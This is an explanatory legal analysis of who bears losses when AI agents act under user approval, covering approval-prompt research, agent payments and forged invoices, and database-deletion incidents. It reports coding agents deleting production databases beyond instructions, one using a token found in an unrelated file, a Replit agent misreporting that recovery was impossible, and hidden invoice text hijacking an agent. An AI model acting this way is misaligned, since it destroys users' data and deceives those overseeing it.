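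Claude Code's prompt, which gives a description and the literal command, is closest to the second interface. If the developer's prompt had stated the consequence, it might have read "This command would delete the live orders database." To write that, the software has to identify which database is live. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks an agent's earlier steps to find such consequences, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100.

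The experiment did not measure fatigue. Twelve decisions are far fewer than many users face in a day, and most requests in real use are safe, which gives people more reason to stop reading. The fourth interface also took about 17 seconds longer per prompt than the first. That would add about 14 minutes over 50 prompts, and some users would probably turn the prompts off.

### What an approval log can measure

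A company can also check whether its own staff are examining prompts. Under a draft proposal in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a bank could describe an agent as working under human approval only if its logs showed that people were really reviewing what it did. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US.

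The bank would look at how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the prompt names the specific resource the action would affect. It could also occasionally insert a wrong but harmless proposal, and intercept it before it takes effect, to see how many reviewers notice. If people were approving reflexively, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

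Each measure has weaknesses. A low rejection rate may mean that the agent rarely proposes bad actions. A two-minute delay may mean that the reviewer was reading or that she was doing something else. A very short delay is more informative, because nobody can read a long command and think through its effects in half a second.

### What this evidence can prove in court

If the developer sues her vendor over the deleted database, she could use these studies to argue that the vendor should have expected her to approve the command without examining it. If the vendor had published figures like Anthropic's, she could quote them, since US courts generally let a party use its opponent's statements as evidence. If the vendor could have predicted her approval, a court is also less likely to treat it as an independent cause that relieves the vendor of responsibility.

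She could then argue that a better prompt was feasible, which matters because makers are expected to adopt reasonable safer designs instead of relying on warnings. Hossain and colleagues' experiment would help her, but the vendor would point out that only 20 people used each interface and that the clearest one took twice as long as the ordinary prompt. She would also have to show that the better prompt would have changed her decision, and people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when the prompt stated the consequence.

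If the vendor improved its prompt after her loss, US federal courts generally would not let her use the change to prove negligence or a defect. They might allow it as evidence if the vendor claimed a better prompt had been impossible.

She could also propose automated review as the safer design and cite auto mode's results. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the software missed 17 per cent. Anthropic also warned that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The vendor could use such a warning to argue that she should have checked a command affecting a live database herself.

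The same article gives the developer a more useful example, a mistake from Anthropic's internal records. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only local ones. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such a deletion because the request was too vague to authorise it. If the developer's vendor had a similar rule, she could ask why the vendor treated "clean-up" as too vague when a user wrote it but clear enough when its own agent did.

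The vendor's best evidence that the user was careless would be the log of her approvals. Suppose it shows that she approved the command in half a second, after approving 200 others without rejecting any. That would support reducing her damages under comparative fault. But it would weaken a defence of assumption of risk, which depends on her having understood what she was accepting, because it suggests that she never read the command.

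She could answer that most people would have done the same. That is relevant but not decisive, because courts ask what a reasonable person would do, and a common habit can still be careless. A stronger reply is that companies make users responsible for nearly all oversight without giving them the tools to do it well, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A court that agreed might assign her a smaller share of the fault.

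None of these studies can show what she understood when she clicked. If 86 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command, she could still have read every prompt, and even a careful reader can misunderstand a command. A court would have to rely on evidence about her, such as her testimony, how long she took, and whether she opened the full command. Her messages to the agent could be especially informative. If she had asked whether the database was live and the agent wrongly told her it was a test copy, the log would show that she was paying attention but approved the command on a false belief.

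## Who pays when an AI agent makes a payment its user approved?

If a householder's AI agent pays a forged invoice, who bears the loss depends mainly on the payment method and how much the householder saw before approving. A British bank would probably have to refund most of a £2,400 transfer. An American bank would probably owe nothing for a similar debit payment, but a customer who paid by credit card would have a good chance of recovering the money. No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent yet, so most of these answers are predictions.

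### One forged invoice, three kinds of approval

Suppose the forged builder's invoice from the earlier example is for £2,400 in Britain or $3,200 in the United States. The householder might have approved the payment in any of these ways:

- **Exact approval:** The prompt accurately shows the amount, the builder's name and the account number on the invoice. He approves, not knowing that the account is the fraudster's.
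- **Misdescribed payment:** The prompt tells him the money will go to the account he used last time, but the agent has replaced that account number with the one in the email.
- **Exceeded standing approval:** He has let the agent pay bills of up to £500 or $500 from people he has paid before. It pays the invoice without asking.

For the business wire, a company's employee gives the approval instead. The table covers users who report the problem promptly and were not grossly negligent. "Settled" means that the answer under existing rules is the same however a court classifies the agent. "Arguable" means that both sides have a serious case, and "open" means that no existing rule fits well.

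| | Exact approval | Misdescribed payment | Exceeded standing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit transfer | Settled: he loses $3,200 | Arguable: he probably loses $3,200 | Arguable: he probably loses $3,200 |
| US credit card | Arguable: he probably recovers $3,200 | Arguable: he probably loses at most $50 | Arguable: he probably loses at most $50 |
| US business wire | Settled: the company loses $3,200 | Settled if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure: the company loses $3,200 | Settled on the same condition: the company loses $3,200 |
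| UK bank transfer | Arguable: the bank probably refunds £2,300 | Arguable: the bank probably refunds £2,300 or more | Open: he could recover nearly everything or nothing |
| Claim against the agent's vendor | Open: he saw every detail | Open: he can cite the false description | Open: he can cite the broken limit |

### Why debit users usually lose

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority. If the householder approved the exact payment, the transfer was authorised however a court classifies the agent. He either started it himself, using the agent as a tool, or gave the agent authority to start it for him.

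He has a stronger case if the prompt was wrong or the agent ignored his limit, but the same two problems remain. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so if the agent is only a tool, no other person started the transfer. If the vendor started it through its software, the vendor is a person, but he gave the vendor access to his account, so he is probably responsible for the payment, like the man whose sister withdrew too much with his card.

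### Does giving an agent access authorise everything it does?

The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats liability between users and banks as largely settled. In its view, giving a password to an agent is no different from giving it to a person, and the user bears the consequences unless the user has told the bank that the agent no longer has permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin sees the main uncertainty in disputes between users and the companies that supply the agents.

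The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for American retail banks, is less certain. It leaves open whether a consumer who connects an agent to his account has given it an "access device" in the legal sense, and asks what happens if someone compromises the agent. The association's doubts are more persuasive because its members would benefit from Goodwin's answer. But the association also has a reason to stress the gaps in the law, because it suggests that the industry fill them with private rules.

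Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns that banks may have to pay for agents' mistakes. It points to banks' duty under Regulation E to correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. The householder could argue that sending $3,200 to the wrong account was an incorrect transfer. The bank would reply that it carried out the order it received, and that argument seems stronger.

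The argument might be stronger against the vendor. Regulation E can apply to a company that issues an access device for an account it does not hold, if it has no agreement with the bank about that access. A vendor that gives users its own payment credential could fall within that rule. If its agent sent money somewhere the user had not chosen, the vendor itself would have made the incorrect transfer.

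The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the meeting behind the bankers' paper. The organisers did not attribute comments to participants, so the paper does not record either group's view. Some attendees wanted consumer rights that no contract could remove. Another proposal would let consumers see the data behind an agent's decision and challenge it, much as they can dispute an entry in a credit report. Only a small minority wanted new legislation. Attendees also doubted that many consumers could recover small losses from vendors, given legal costs and arbitration clauses.

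Goodwin's view is probably the best prediction for someone who typed his bank password into an agent, but it is less convincing if a fraudster took control of the agent. Suppose the forged invoice contained hidden text instructing the agent to empty the householder's savings account. The householder could argue that the fraudster started that transfer after getting access by deception, like a caller who tricks a customer into reading out a security code. The bank would reply that the fraudster never held the password. The householder's argument is weaker for an ordinary forged invoice, with no hidden instructions, because the agent only treated a false bill as genuine.

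How the agent pays also matters. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes a payment token from Stripe and OpenAI that works only for one merchant and one basket total. An agent with such a token does not hold the user's card details, so it is harder to say that the user gave it access to everything.

If an agent starts misbehaving, the user should tell his bank that the agent no longer has permission to make payments, so that any later ones count as unauthorised. Deleting the app does not notify the bank.

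### Why credit cards offer more protection

If the forged invoice links to a card payment page and the householder approved the exact charge, the charge was authorised, so the $50 limit on unauthorised use does not help him. But he can dispute a charge for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and the fraudster has not built anything. The issuer might reply that the real builder did the work, but he was not the seller who charged the card.

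If the prompt was wrong or the agent ignored the user's limit, the user can also argue that the charge was unauthorised because the agent had no actual authority to pay that account. Apparent authority requires the seller to reasonably believe that the agent was authorised to make the purchase, and a fraudster who forged the invoice had no such belief.

An honest shop is in a much better position. Goodwin says the test of authority "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its instructions, but the Consumer Bankers Association calls the question unclear at best. Like the fuel sellers in the *Towers* case, a shop that receives only a card number doesn't know about the user's limit. If the agent also has to show the shop a signed $500 limit, the shop will struggle to justify accepting a $900 order.

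The card issuer usually refunds the customer first. According to DWT's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), card network rules may then let the issuer pass the loss to the acquirer, the merchant's bank. Goodwin expects merchants to bear most such losses in practice, including some that are really buyer's remorse. A shopper who dislikes his agent's choice has an incentive to say he did not accept it. Large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the company that supplies the agent, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. In the forged invoice case, the merchant is the fraudster, so the acquirer may bear the loss if he has disappeared.

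### Business wires

If a company's authorised employee approves the exact $3,200 wire, the company bears the loss under Article 4A. The builder's name on the order gives the company little protection, because the receiving bank can generally rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number identify different people.

If the agent used the employee's login to send a payment she had not approved, the payment may well be legally unauthorised, but the company must still pay if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The exception for thieves who did not get access through the company would not help the company, because the agent was using the company's own login.

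The company's best argument would be that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. If the bank asks for a password and a code sent by email, an agent that can read the email can complete both steps, so neither shows that a person approved anything. If the bank knew that its customers' agents did this, the company could argue that the bank should have asked for something only a person could provide. The bank would reply that the company chose to give software the password and access to the inbox.

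### How a British payment could fall between two rules

In Britain, a user consents to a payment if the agent sends them to their banking app and they approve the actual payee and amount there. Clicking "yes" in the agent's app may not be the form of consent they agreed with their bank.

The householder can then turn to the refund scheme for authorised push payment fraud. The scheme requires that the fraudster deceived "a consumer", and a bank could object that only the software was deceived. That objection is weak if the householder read the forged details and believed them, because the fraudster then deceived him too, through the software. The bank should therefore refund £2,300, after any £100 excess.

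If the agent wrongly told him that the account number had not changed, he could argue that he never consented to paying the new account, so the payment was unauthorised and he should lose at most £35. Alternatively, he could argue that he authorised it because of a scam, so he should get £2,300. The bank might say that the agent's error, rather than the fraudster's lie, misled him. But the agent made that error because it treated the forged invoice as genuine.

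The case of standing approval is harder to decide. Nobody asked the householder about this payment, so he wasn't deceived about it, and the refund scheme may not apply. If he gave the agent his login, the bank may also argue that he authorised whatever the agent did. If the bank won both arguments, he would recover nothing, even though both the agent and the fraudster had acted against his wishes.

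Even if the payment was unauthorised, the bank could try to refuse a refund by arguing that the customer had deliberately or very carelessly failed to keep his login safe. British law therefore treats shared passwords differently from Regulation E. Sharing one does not automatically make every later payment authorised, but the customer may lose his refund.

### What the card networks require

Visa and Mastercard write rules that bind banks and merchants, and those rules often determine who bears a loss. Visa's public rulebook has expressly covered AI agents since April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. It requires identity checks that meet Visa's specifications and a token in place of the card number. Goodwin adds that companies offering these agents must register with the network, authenticate each user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user permitted, and keep records.

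A newsletter from TinyFish, an AI company, also lists an acknowledgement of the cardholder's responsibility and a requirement to keep order confirmations for 120 days. It says the rules hold cardholders responsible as though they had made the purchase themselves. The acknowledgement could not waive a debit cardholder's rights under federal law, but it could be evidence that the cardholder had given the agent authority. The networks' "zero liability" promises apply to unauthorised payments, so they do not settle a dispute about whether the payment was authorised.

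Visa says every purchase in the European trial it announced in July 2026 used a passkey, a credential stored on the customer's device. The passkey linked each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. A user who approves the exact payment this way will find it hard to deny authorising it.

Mastercard has mostly used separate programmes for agents. Its public processing rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework, retailers check that the network has approved an agent, and the agent pays with a token that fits an ordinary checkout form. In March 2026 the company introduced Verifiable Intent, an open standard that links a customer's identity and instructions to the result in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

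Such records help most when the agent broke an instruction, but many complaints will be about poor choices that the instructions allowed. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves him only an hour to clear customs, recheck his bags and make his connection. He could argue that he obviously wanted a ticket he could use, but the airline delivered what it sold. Neither network publicly lists a dispute category for agents' mistakes, according to TinyFish. His best claim may therefore be against the agent's vendor, whose terms may limit what he can recover.

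### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express announced a different approach on 14 April 2026, when few people were using agents to buy things (Fortune, 2026). It plans to protect some customers from charges caused by their agents' mistakes. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this as a future benefit with preliminary terms. The protection would apply only to credit cards issued in the United States and to agents registered with the company. The agent would also have to send American Express a record of the purchase that the customer authenticated.

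An error is eligible if the purchase deviates from that record. The customer must first try to return the item, if possible. American Express would then cover the full charge and other reasonable costs that the error directly caused. It may reject claims that depend on subjective instructions, such as asking for the "best" hotel.

If the householder had authenticated a $500 limit and the agent charged $3,200, the error would appear to qualify. It would not qualify if he had authenticated the exact $3,200 payment, because the agent would have done what the record showed. The flight with the impossible connection would probably not qualify either, unless he had specified a minimum connection time.

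### What a signed mandate proves

The signed records in AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, are called mandates. The merchant signs the basket it is offering, and a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the basket's contents, ties the user's mandate to that basket. If anyone changes the price or the items, the hash no longer matches. If the user approved only limits in advance, the agent signs the final purchase, and the merchant must use conventional code to check the purchase against each limit.

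The first version of AP2 included a guide to the evidence in common disputes. In one example, an agent chooses blue shoes when the user wanted red. If the user approved a basket showing blue shoes, his signed mandate records that he approved the wrong item. If the agent bought them in his absence, comparing his signed instructions with the order should reveal the mistake. The guide is not binding, since each payment network sets its own liability rules.

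A valid mandate is good evidence that someone with the right key approved particular terms and that nobody altered them afterwards. But it does not show that the person read or understood the terms, or that the bill was genuine. If the householder signed a mandate for £2,400 with the fraudster's account number on it, every signature would be valid, and the bank could use the record against him.

A mandate may also misstate what the user asked for. In the first version, the mandate for purchases made in the user's absence could include the agent's summary of his request. If he asked for "two cheap seats together" and the agent wrote "two cheap seats", the signed mandate would omit the requirement that the seats be together. The original conversation would then be better evidence of his request than the mandate.

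The user may not have signed the record himself, because the current version of AP2 also accepts signatures from companies on a list of trusted agent providers. In a dispute between the user and his agent's vendor, the vendor's signature may prove little more than its own belief that he had agreed. A signature from a key on his own phone would be stronger evidence, although someone else might have used the phone.

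Mandates can still help a user whose agent exceeds its instructions. If he signed a mandate with a $500 limit and an honest shop accepted a $900 order under it, both he and his bank could use the mandate as evidence against the shop. Without a mandate, he would have to prove what limit he had set, and the evidence might exist only on the vendor's servers.

### Payments with no one to reverse them

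All these protections depend partly on which payment method the agent chooses. Some agents can pay with stablecoins instead of through a bank or card network. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. An agent using x402 can receive a bill and pay it immediately without a person being involved, and the customer has no right to have the payment reversed.

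If the householder's agent paid the forged invoice this way, he could not ask a card issuer to reverse the charge, and FBT Gibbons sees no protection under Regulation E. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transfers, but usually only when a court or the police request it. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents will choose such systems because they are cheaper, and users may not notice that they have lost protection until something goes wrong. A vendor could reduce that risk by asking users to approve the payment method as well as the amount.

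### What governments are considering

The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, asks in question 15 whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. The government acknowledges that the existing regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use, but it has not yet proposed an answer.

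The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is likely to write many of the detailed rules. The government has committed to start revoking the current regulations on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can replace them with rules based more on results. This could make it easier for agents to pay without a fresh fingerprint or code each time, but the user would lose a chance to notice a mistake. The government may keep important consumer rights in legislation.

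The FCA is also absorbing the Payment Systems Regulator, which created the refund scheme for scams. It will probably have to decide whether the scheme covers payments made when a fraudster deceives an agent instead of its user. The government has allowed banks to delay some payments for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect this kind of fraud and need time to contact the customer. If the householder's bank noticed that his agent was about to pay an unfamiliar account, it could use that delay to ask him directly about the payment.

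The United States has moved more slowly. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association found no federal guidance specific to agents' payments and did not expect any soon. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began reconsidering in August 2025 who may access financial data on a consumer's behalf, and whether such a representative must owe the consumer a duty of loyalty. FBT Gibbons expects this review to affect which companies can offer agents, but not who pays when an agent exceeds its permission.

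The British consultation also asks which international developments, such as the EU's recent payments reforms, Britain should reflect in its own rules. Under another British proposal, which could matter more for standing approvals, banks might have to let a regulated payment company register a customer's mandate for a series of future payments. If the householder's £500 limit were part of that mandate, a payment of £2,400 would breach terms that his bank held.

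## Who pays when an approved command destroys data or harms someone else?

In the United States, a business usually bears most of the loss when an agent deletes its data, because the vendor's terms limit what the vendor owes, even if a court finds the vendor mainly to blame. Neither those terms nor the user's approval binds outsiders, who can sue the user's company, the vendor or both. But outsiders who lose only money may have no claim against a vendor they never dealt with.

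### What did Alexey Grigorev approve?

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The same AWS setup held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

He managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing platform and began building a second one. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the new duplicates.

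While Claude was doing that, Grigorev fetched an archive containing the old state file, which listed the live course platform. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing. Claude then wrote: "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It added that this would be cleaner than removing the resources by other means. The command deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought that meant only the duplicates, so he let it run. It deleted the database, the rest of the platform and the automated backups.

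Accounts differ on whether he approved the command. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, opens with a summary that refers to "the command he approved". In the interview, he says he was using a mode that skips permission checks. He remembers that the agent suggested the command and that he thought "Let's nuke it", but he does not describe clicking or typing yes. His own post also mentions a Terraform "auto-approve" command, which skips the usual confirmation step where Terraform lists everything it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes".

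Most likely, he had given a standing approval, saw what the agent was about to do and did not stop it. That can still count as consent, because under section 892 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts people can show willingness by inaction. But he was willing to let the agent delete duplicates, not the course platform, and the agent had helped cause his mistake by unpacking the archive.

An ordinary approval prompt might not have saved the database. When a reader asked whether a check before deletions would have prevented the loss, a reply evidently from Grigorev said it would most likely still have happened, because he saw the agent running the command and "was fine with it". If he sued, Anthropic could use that reply to argue that the missing prompt made no difference. He could answer that Terraform's own list would have named the live database, which he had told the agent not to touch.

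A court would also find plenty of evidence that Grigorev was careless. Claude had recommended keeping the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Earlier that evening, the agent had started creating resources while he was still wondering why the plan listed a hundred instead of five or six. He stopped it, but apparently left the permission checks off. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on his new laptop, and Grigorev calls the incident "my fault".

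AWS found a copy of the database that he could not see and restored it after 24 hours. He had to buy a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. He does not mention asking Anthropic for compensation.

### Two deletions without approval

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while doing routine work in a test environment. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, his cloud provider. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

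The volume held the live database and its backups. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's chief executive later intervened, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane had contacted lawyers, but the published accounts mention neither a lawsuit nor a payment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

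Crane would not have to explain away an approval, but Cursor could still argue that PocketOS was careless to leave a powerful token in a file. Crane would reply that nobody at his company knew how powerful it was. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice of access level obvious. He also writes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to software deletions. Crane could cite the dashboard's delay, which existed before his loss, as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

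In the other case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his production database although he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). It told him that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

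Masad also promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", as NDTV (2025) reports. The accounts of these three incidents mention no other compensation. All three users got their data back, so their lasting losses were much smaller than they first appeared. This may help explain why courts have had so little to decide.

### Is a deleted database damaged property?

A claim over deleted data faces an obstacle whether or not anyone approved the command, because English and American law treat property damage differently from purely financial loss. Someone who carelessly damages another person's property normally has to pay for the damage and the resulting lost profits, but someone who carelessly causes only financial loss usually owes nothing unless a contract or a special relationship makes them responsible.

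The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows which losses a victim can recover. Workmen cut the power cable to a factory, which damaged the metal in its furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 profit it lost on four more batches that it could not melt while the power was off.

If a database is property, the developer's company resembles the owner of the spoilt metal and can claim the lost sales as well as the cost of rebuilding. If it is not, the whole $100,000 may be financial loss. Courts have treated data differently in different contexts:

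- In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that a person can sue for conversion of electronic records, much as he could for paper ones.
- In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not "tangible property" under an insurance policy.
- In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a contractor could not keep a database as security for unpaid bills, because nobody can physically possess one.

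None of these cases involved a careless deletion, so they don't settle the question. *Thyroff* is the most useful to the developer's company, but conversion normally requires a deliberate act.

American product liability has a similar limit. In *East River Steamship* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that when a defective product damages only itself, a commercial buyer has to rely on its contract. The case applied maritime law to ships' turbines, but most states have a similar rule. The company's orders were never part of the agent, so if they are property at all, they would be "other property", which the rule doesn't cover. The company would also have to persuade the court that the agent is a product.

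A contract between the parties can make a negligence claim even harder. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court did not let a borrower sue his bank for negligence over how it handled his requests to change his loan, because the claim arose from their contract. An agent's vendor would argue that the contract also governs a badly performed clean-up.

### The $100,000 deletion in three versions

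Suppose the developer's company pays the vendor $1,000 a month under a business contract that caps liability at 12 months' fees, or $12,000. The agent deletes the production database, and the company loses $100,000.

In the first version, the prompt reads "This permanently deletes the live orders database, which has no backup." The developer clicks yes because she is thinking of a different database. The company has almost no contract claim, since the agent did what the prompt described. In negligence, the company could argue that an agent asked to free up space should never have proposed deleting live orders. The vendor would reply that her informed decision caused the loss. In the few states that keep assumption of risk as a complete defence, the vendor might owe nothing. In product liability, the company could still propose a safer design, but a jury could give the accurate warning a lot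 of weight.

In the second version, the prompt calls the command a "clean-up" of unused resources. The company may have trouble arguing that the vendor broke a promise about what the command would do. Such a promise is normally a warranty only if it is part of the bargain, and the company made its bargain weeks before the prompt appeared.

Negligence is more promising here, partly because of an exception to the bar on recovering purely financial loss. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that carelessly gives others false information to guide them in their business transactions can be liable for their financial loss if they justifiably relied on it. The vendor would argue that approving a command is not a business transaction, and that a trained developer was not justified in relying on the description when she could read the command below it. In product liability,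 the false description could itself be a defect, because the prompt is where the product is supposed to warn its user.

In the third version, the approval prompts are off and the agent runs the command without asking. If the contract requires the company to supervise the agent appropriately for the task, letting it work unsupervised with access to a live database may breach the contract. The negligence claim depends on who turned the prompts off. If the developer did so after a specific warning, her position resembles that of Choice Escrow, which declined its bank's safeguard, though no statute protects her vendor as one protected the bank. If the vendor supplied the agent with the prompts off, it chose to rely on its automatic safeguards, and the company could argue in negligence or product liability that those safeguards should have blocked the deletion of live data.

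The percentages in the table are illustrative, since no court has divided fault in such a case. They are based on the assumption that the vendor was careless, that no complete defence applies and that the company can recover financial loss. The developer was doing her job, so her carelessness counts as the company's.

| Version | Company's share of fault | Award in California | Award in Kansas or Tennessee | Award after the $12,000 cap |
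|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prompt | 80% | $20,000 | Nothing | $12,000 in California, nothing in the others |
| Misleading prompt | 30% | $70,000 | $70,000 | $12,000 in all three |
| Prompts off | 60% | $40,000 | Nothing | $12,000 in California, nothing in the others |

The cap removes most of the difference between the three versions. In California, the company could be up to 88 per cent at fault and still collect the full $12,000, so neither side has much reason to pay experts to argue about what the developer understood. The company may get even less if its contract also excludes lost data and lost profits, since those could make up the whole claim.

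The argument about the prompt matters again if the company can defeat the cap, most plausibly by proving gross negligence. In the misleading version, defeating the cap would add $58,000 to its award. Evidence that the developer read her screen carefully would not help much to prove gross negligence, which depends largely on what the vendor knew.

### Claims by people who approved nothing

The developer's approval gives her company no defence against customers whose orders disappeared. If the company promised to keep their records or deliver their goods, it has broken that promise whether a person or an AI agent ran the command. Its own terms may limit what it owes them.

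The rental firms that used PocketOS could find it difficult to recover their losses from its suppliers, Cursor and Railway. They had a contract with PocketOS, but probably none with either supplier that covered this data. Most of their losses were staff time and disrupted business, so a negligence claim against either supplier would face the bar on recovering purely financial loss. If the firms sued PocketOS instead, it could try to recover the money from Cursor and Railway, subject to the suppliers' terms.

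Physical injury removes that obstacle. Suppose the deleted database also held a clinic's allergy records, and without them the clinic gives a patient a drug that makes her seriously ill. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $200,000. She can argue that the developer was careless to approve the command. Employers are normally liable when staff are careless in doing their jobs, so she would sue the developer's employer, although the developer could be personally liable too.

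Leave aside any fault by the clinic, and suppose a jury puts 60 per cent of the responsibility on the company and 40 per cent on the vendor. This split is also illustrative. In California, each of them is liable to the patient for the whole of her bills and lost earnings, and whichever pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other. Who finally bears the loss could depend on whom she collects from:

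| Patient collects $200,000 from | Claim against the other | Company bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, and the cap does not apply | $80,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| The company, and the cap applies | $80,000, cut to $12,000 | $188,000 | $12,000 |
| The vendor | $120,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |

The cap cannot reduce what the patient receives, because she never agreed to it. But it may reduce what the company can reclaim from the vendor, depending on the wording of their contract. If an individual user had promised the vendor a broad indemnity and the patient collected from the vendor, the vendor might try to make the user repay the full $200,000, although courts are often reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the protected party's own negligence.

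### A user says yes and a platform says no

A third party may also object to the agent's presence, even if it causes no damage. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

The injunction Amazon won in March rested on the view that a user's permission is not enough once a website has prohibited the agent, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains.

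The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win, because the user, not Perplexity, was "accessing" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the judges reached the same conclusion under the California law.

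The reasoning depends on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes it as unable to "operate wholly independently" of the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions. A court might rule differently on an agent that logged in directly from its vendor's servers.

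The court found that Perplexity was probably not the one entering Amazon's computers, so it probably did not need Amazon's permission under these laws. The court did not hold that a user's permission overrides a platform's objection. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that platforms may now turn to their terms of service instead. That could be worse for users, because they accepted those terms, and a customer who lets an agent into her account could be breaking her contract with the shop.

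Vendors may also quote the ruling in other disputes. A vendor could argue that if the user is the one who accesses a website through an agent, the user is also the one who deletes a database through it. The developer would reply that the judges were interpreting one word in a computer crime statute and did not decide who pays for an agent's mistakes.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider blocking the agent, leaving in place an opinion that such a block "would impair consumer choice". Amazon then amended its complaint, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that the assistant works differently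 from how Perplexity described it, that may weaken the factual basis of the August ruling. Amazon has also blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store.

### Can anyone blame the AI?

California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. If California law governed the PocketOS deletion, Cursor could not escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. PocketOS could not raise that defence against the rental firms either, because it was using the agent.

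Under the law, the injured person still has to prove a claim. Defendants keep their other defences and can offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far other people were at fault. A vendor that cannot blame the software has more reason to blame the person who approved the command. Approval logs may therefore become more important in California, to vendors that want to reduce their share of liability and to users who want to show that the approval prompt misled them.

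Under AB 316, it may be hard to distinguish a forbidden defence from a permitted one. A defendant cannot argue that the model decided to act by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen that a login problem would lead to a deletion, even though both arguments may rest on the same facts. AB 316 also leaves the ordinary rules on comparative fault to determine how much blame a person deserves for approving an action she did not understand.

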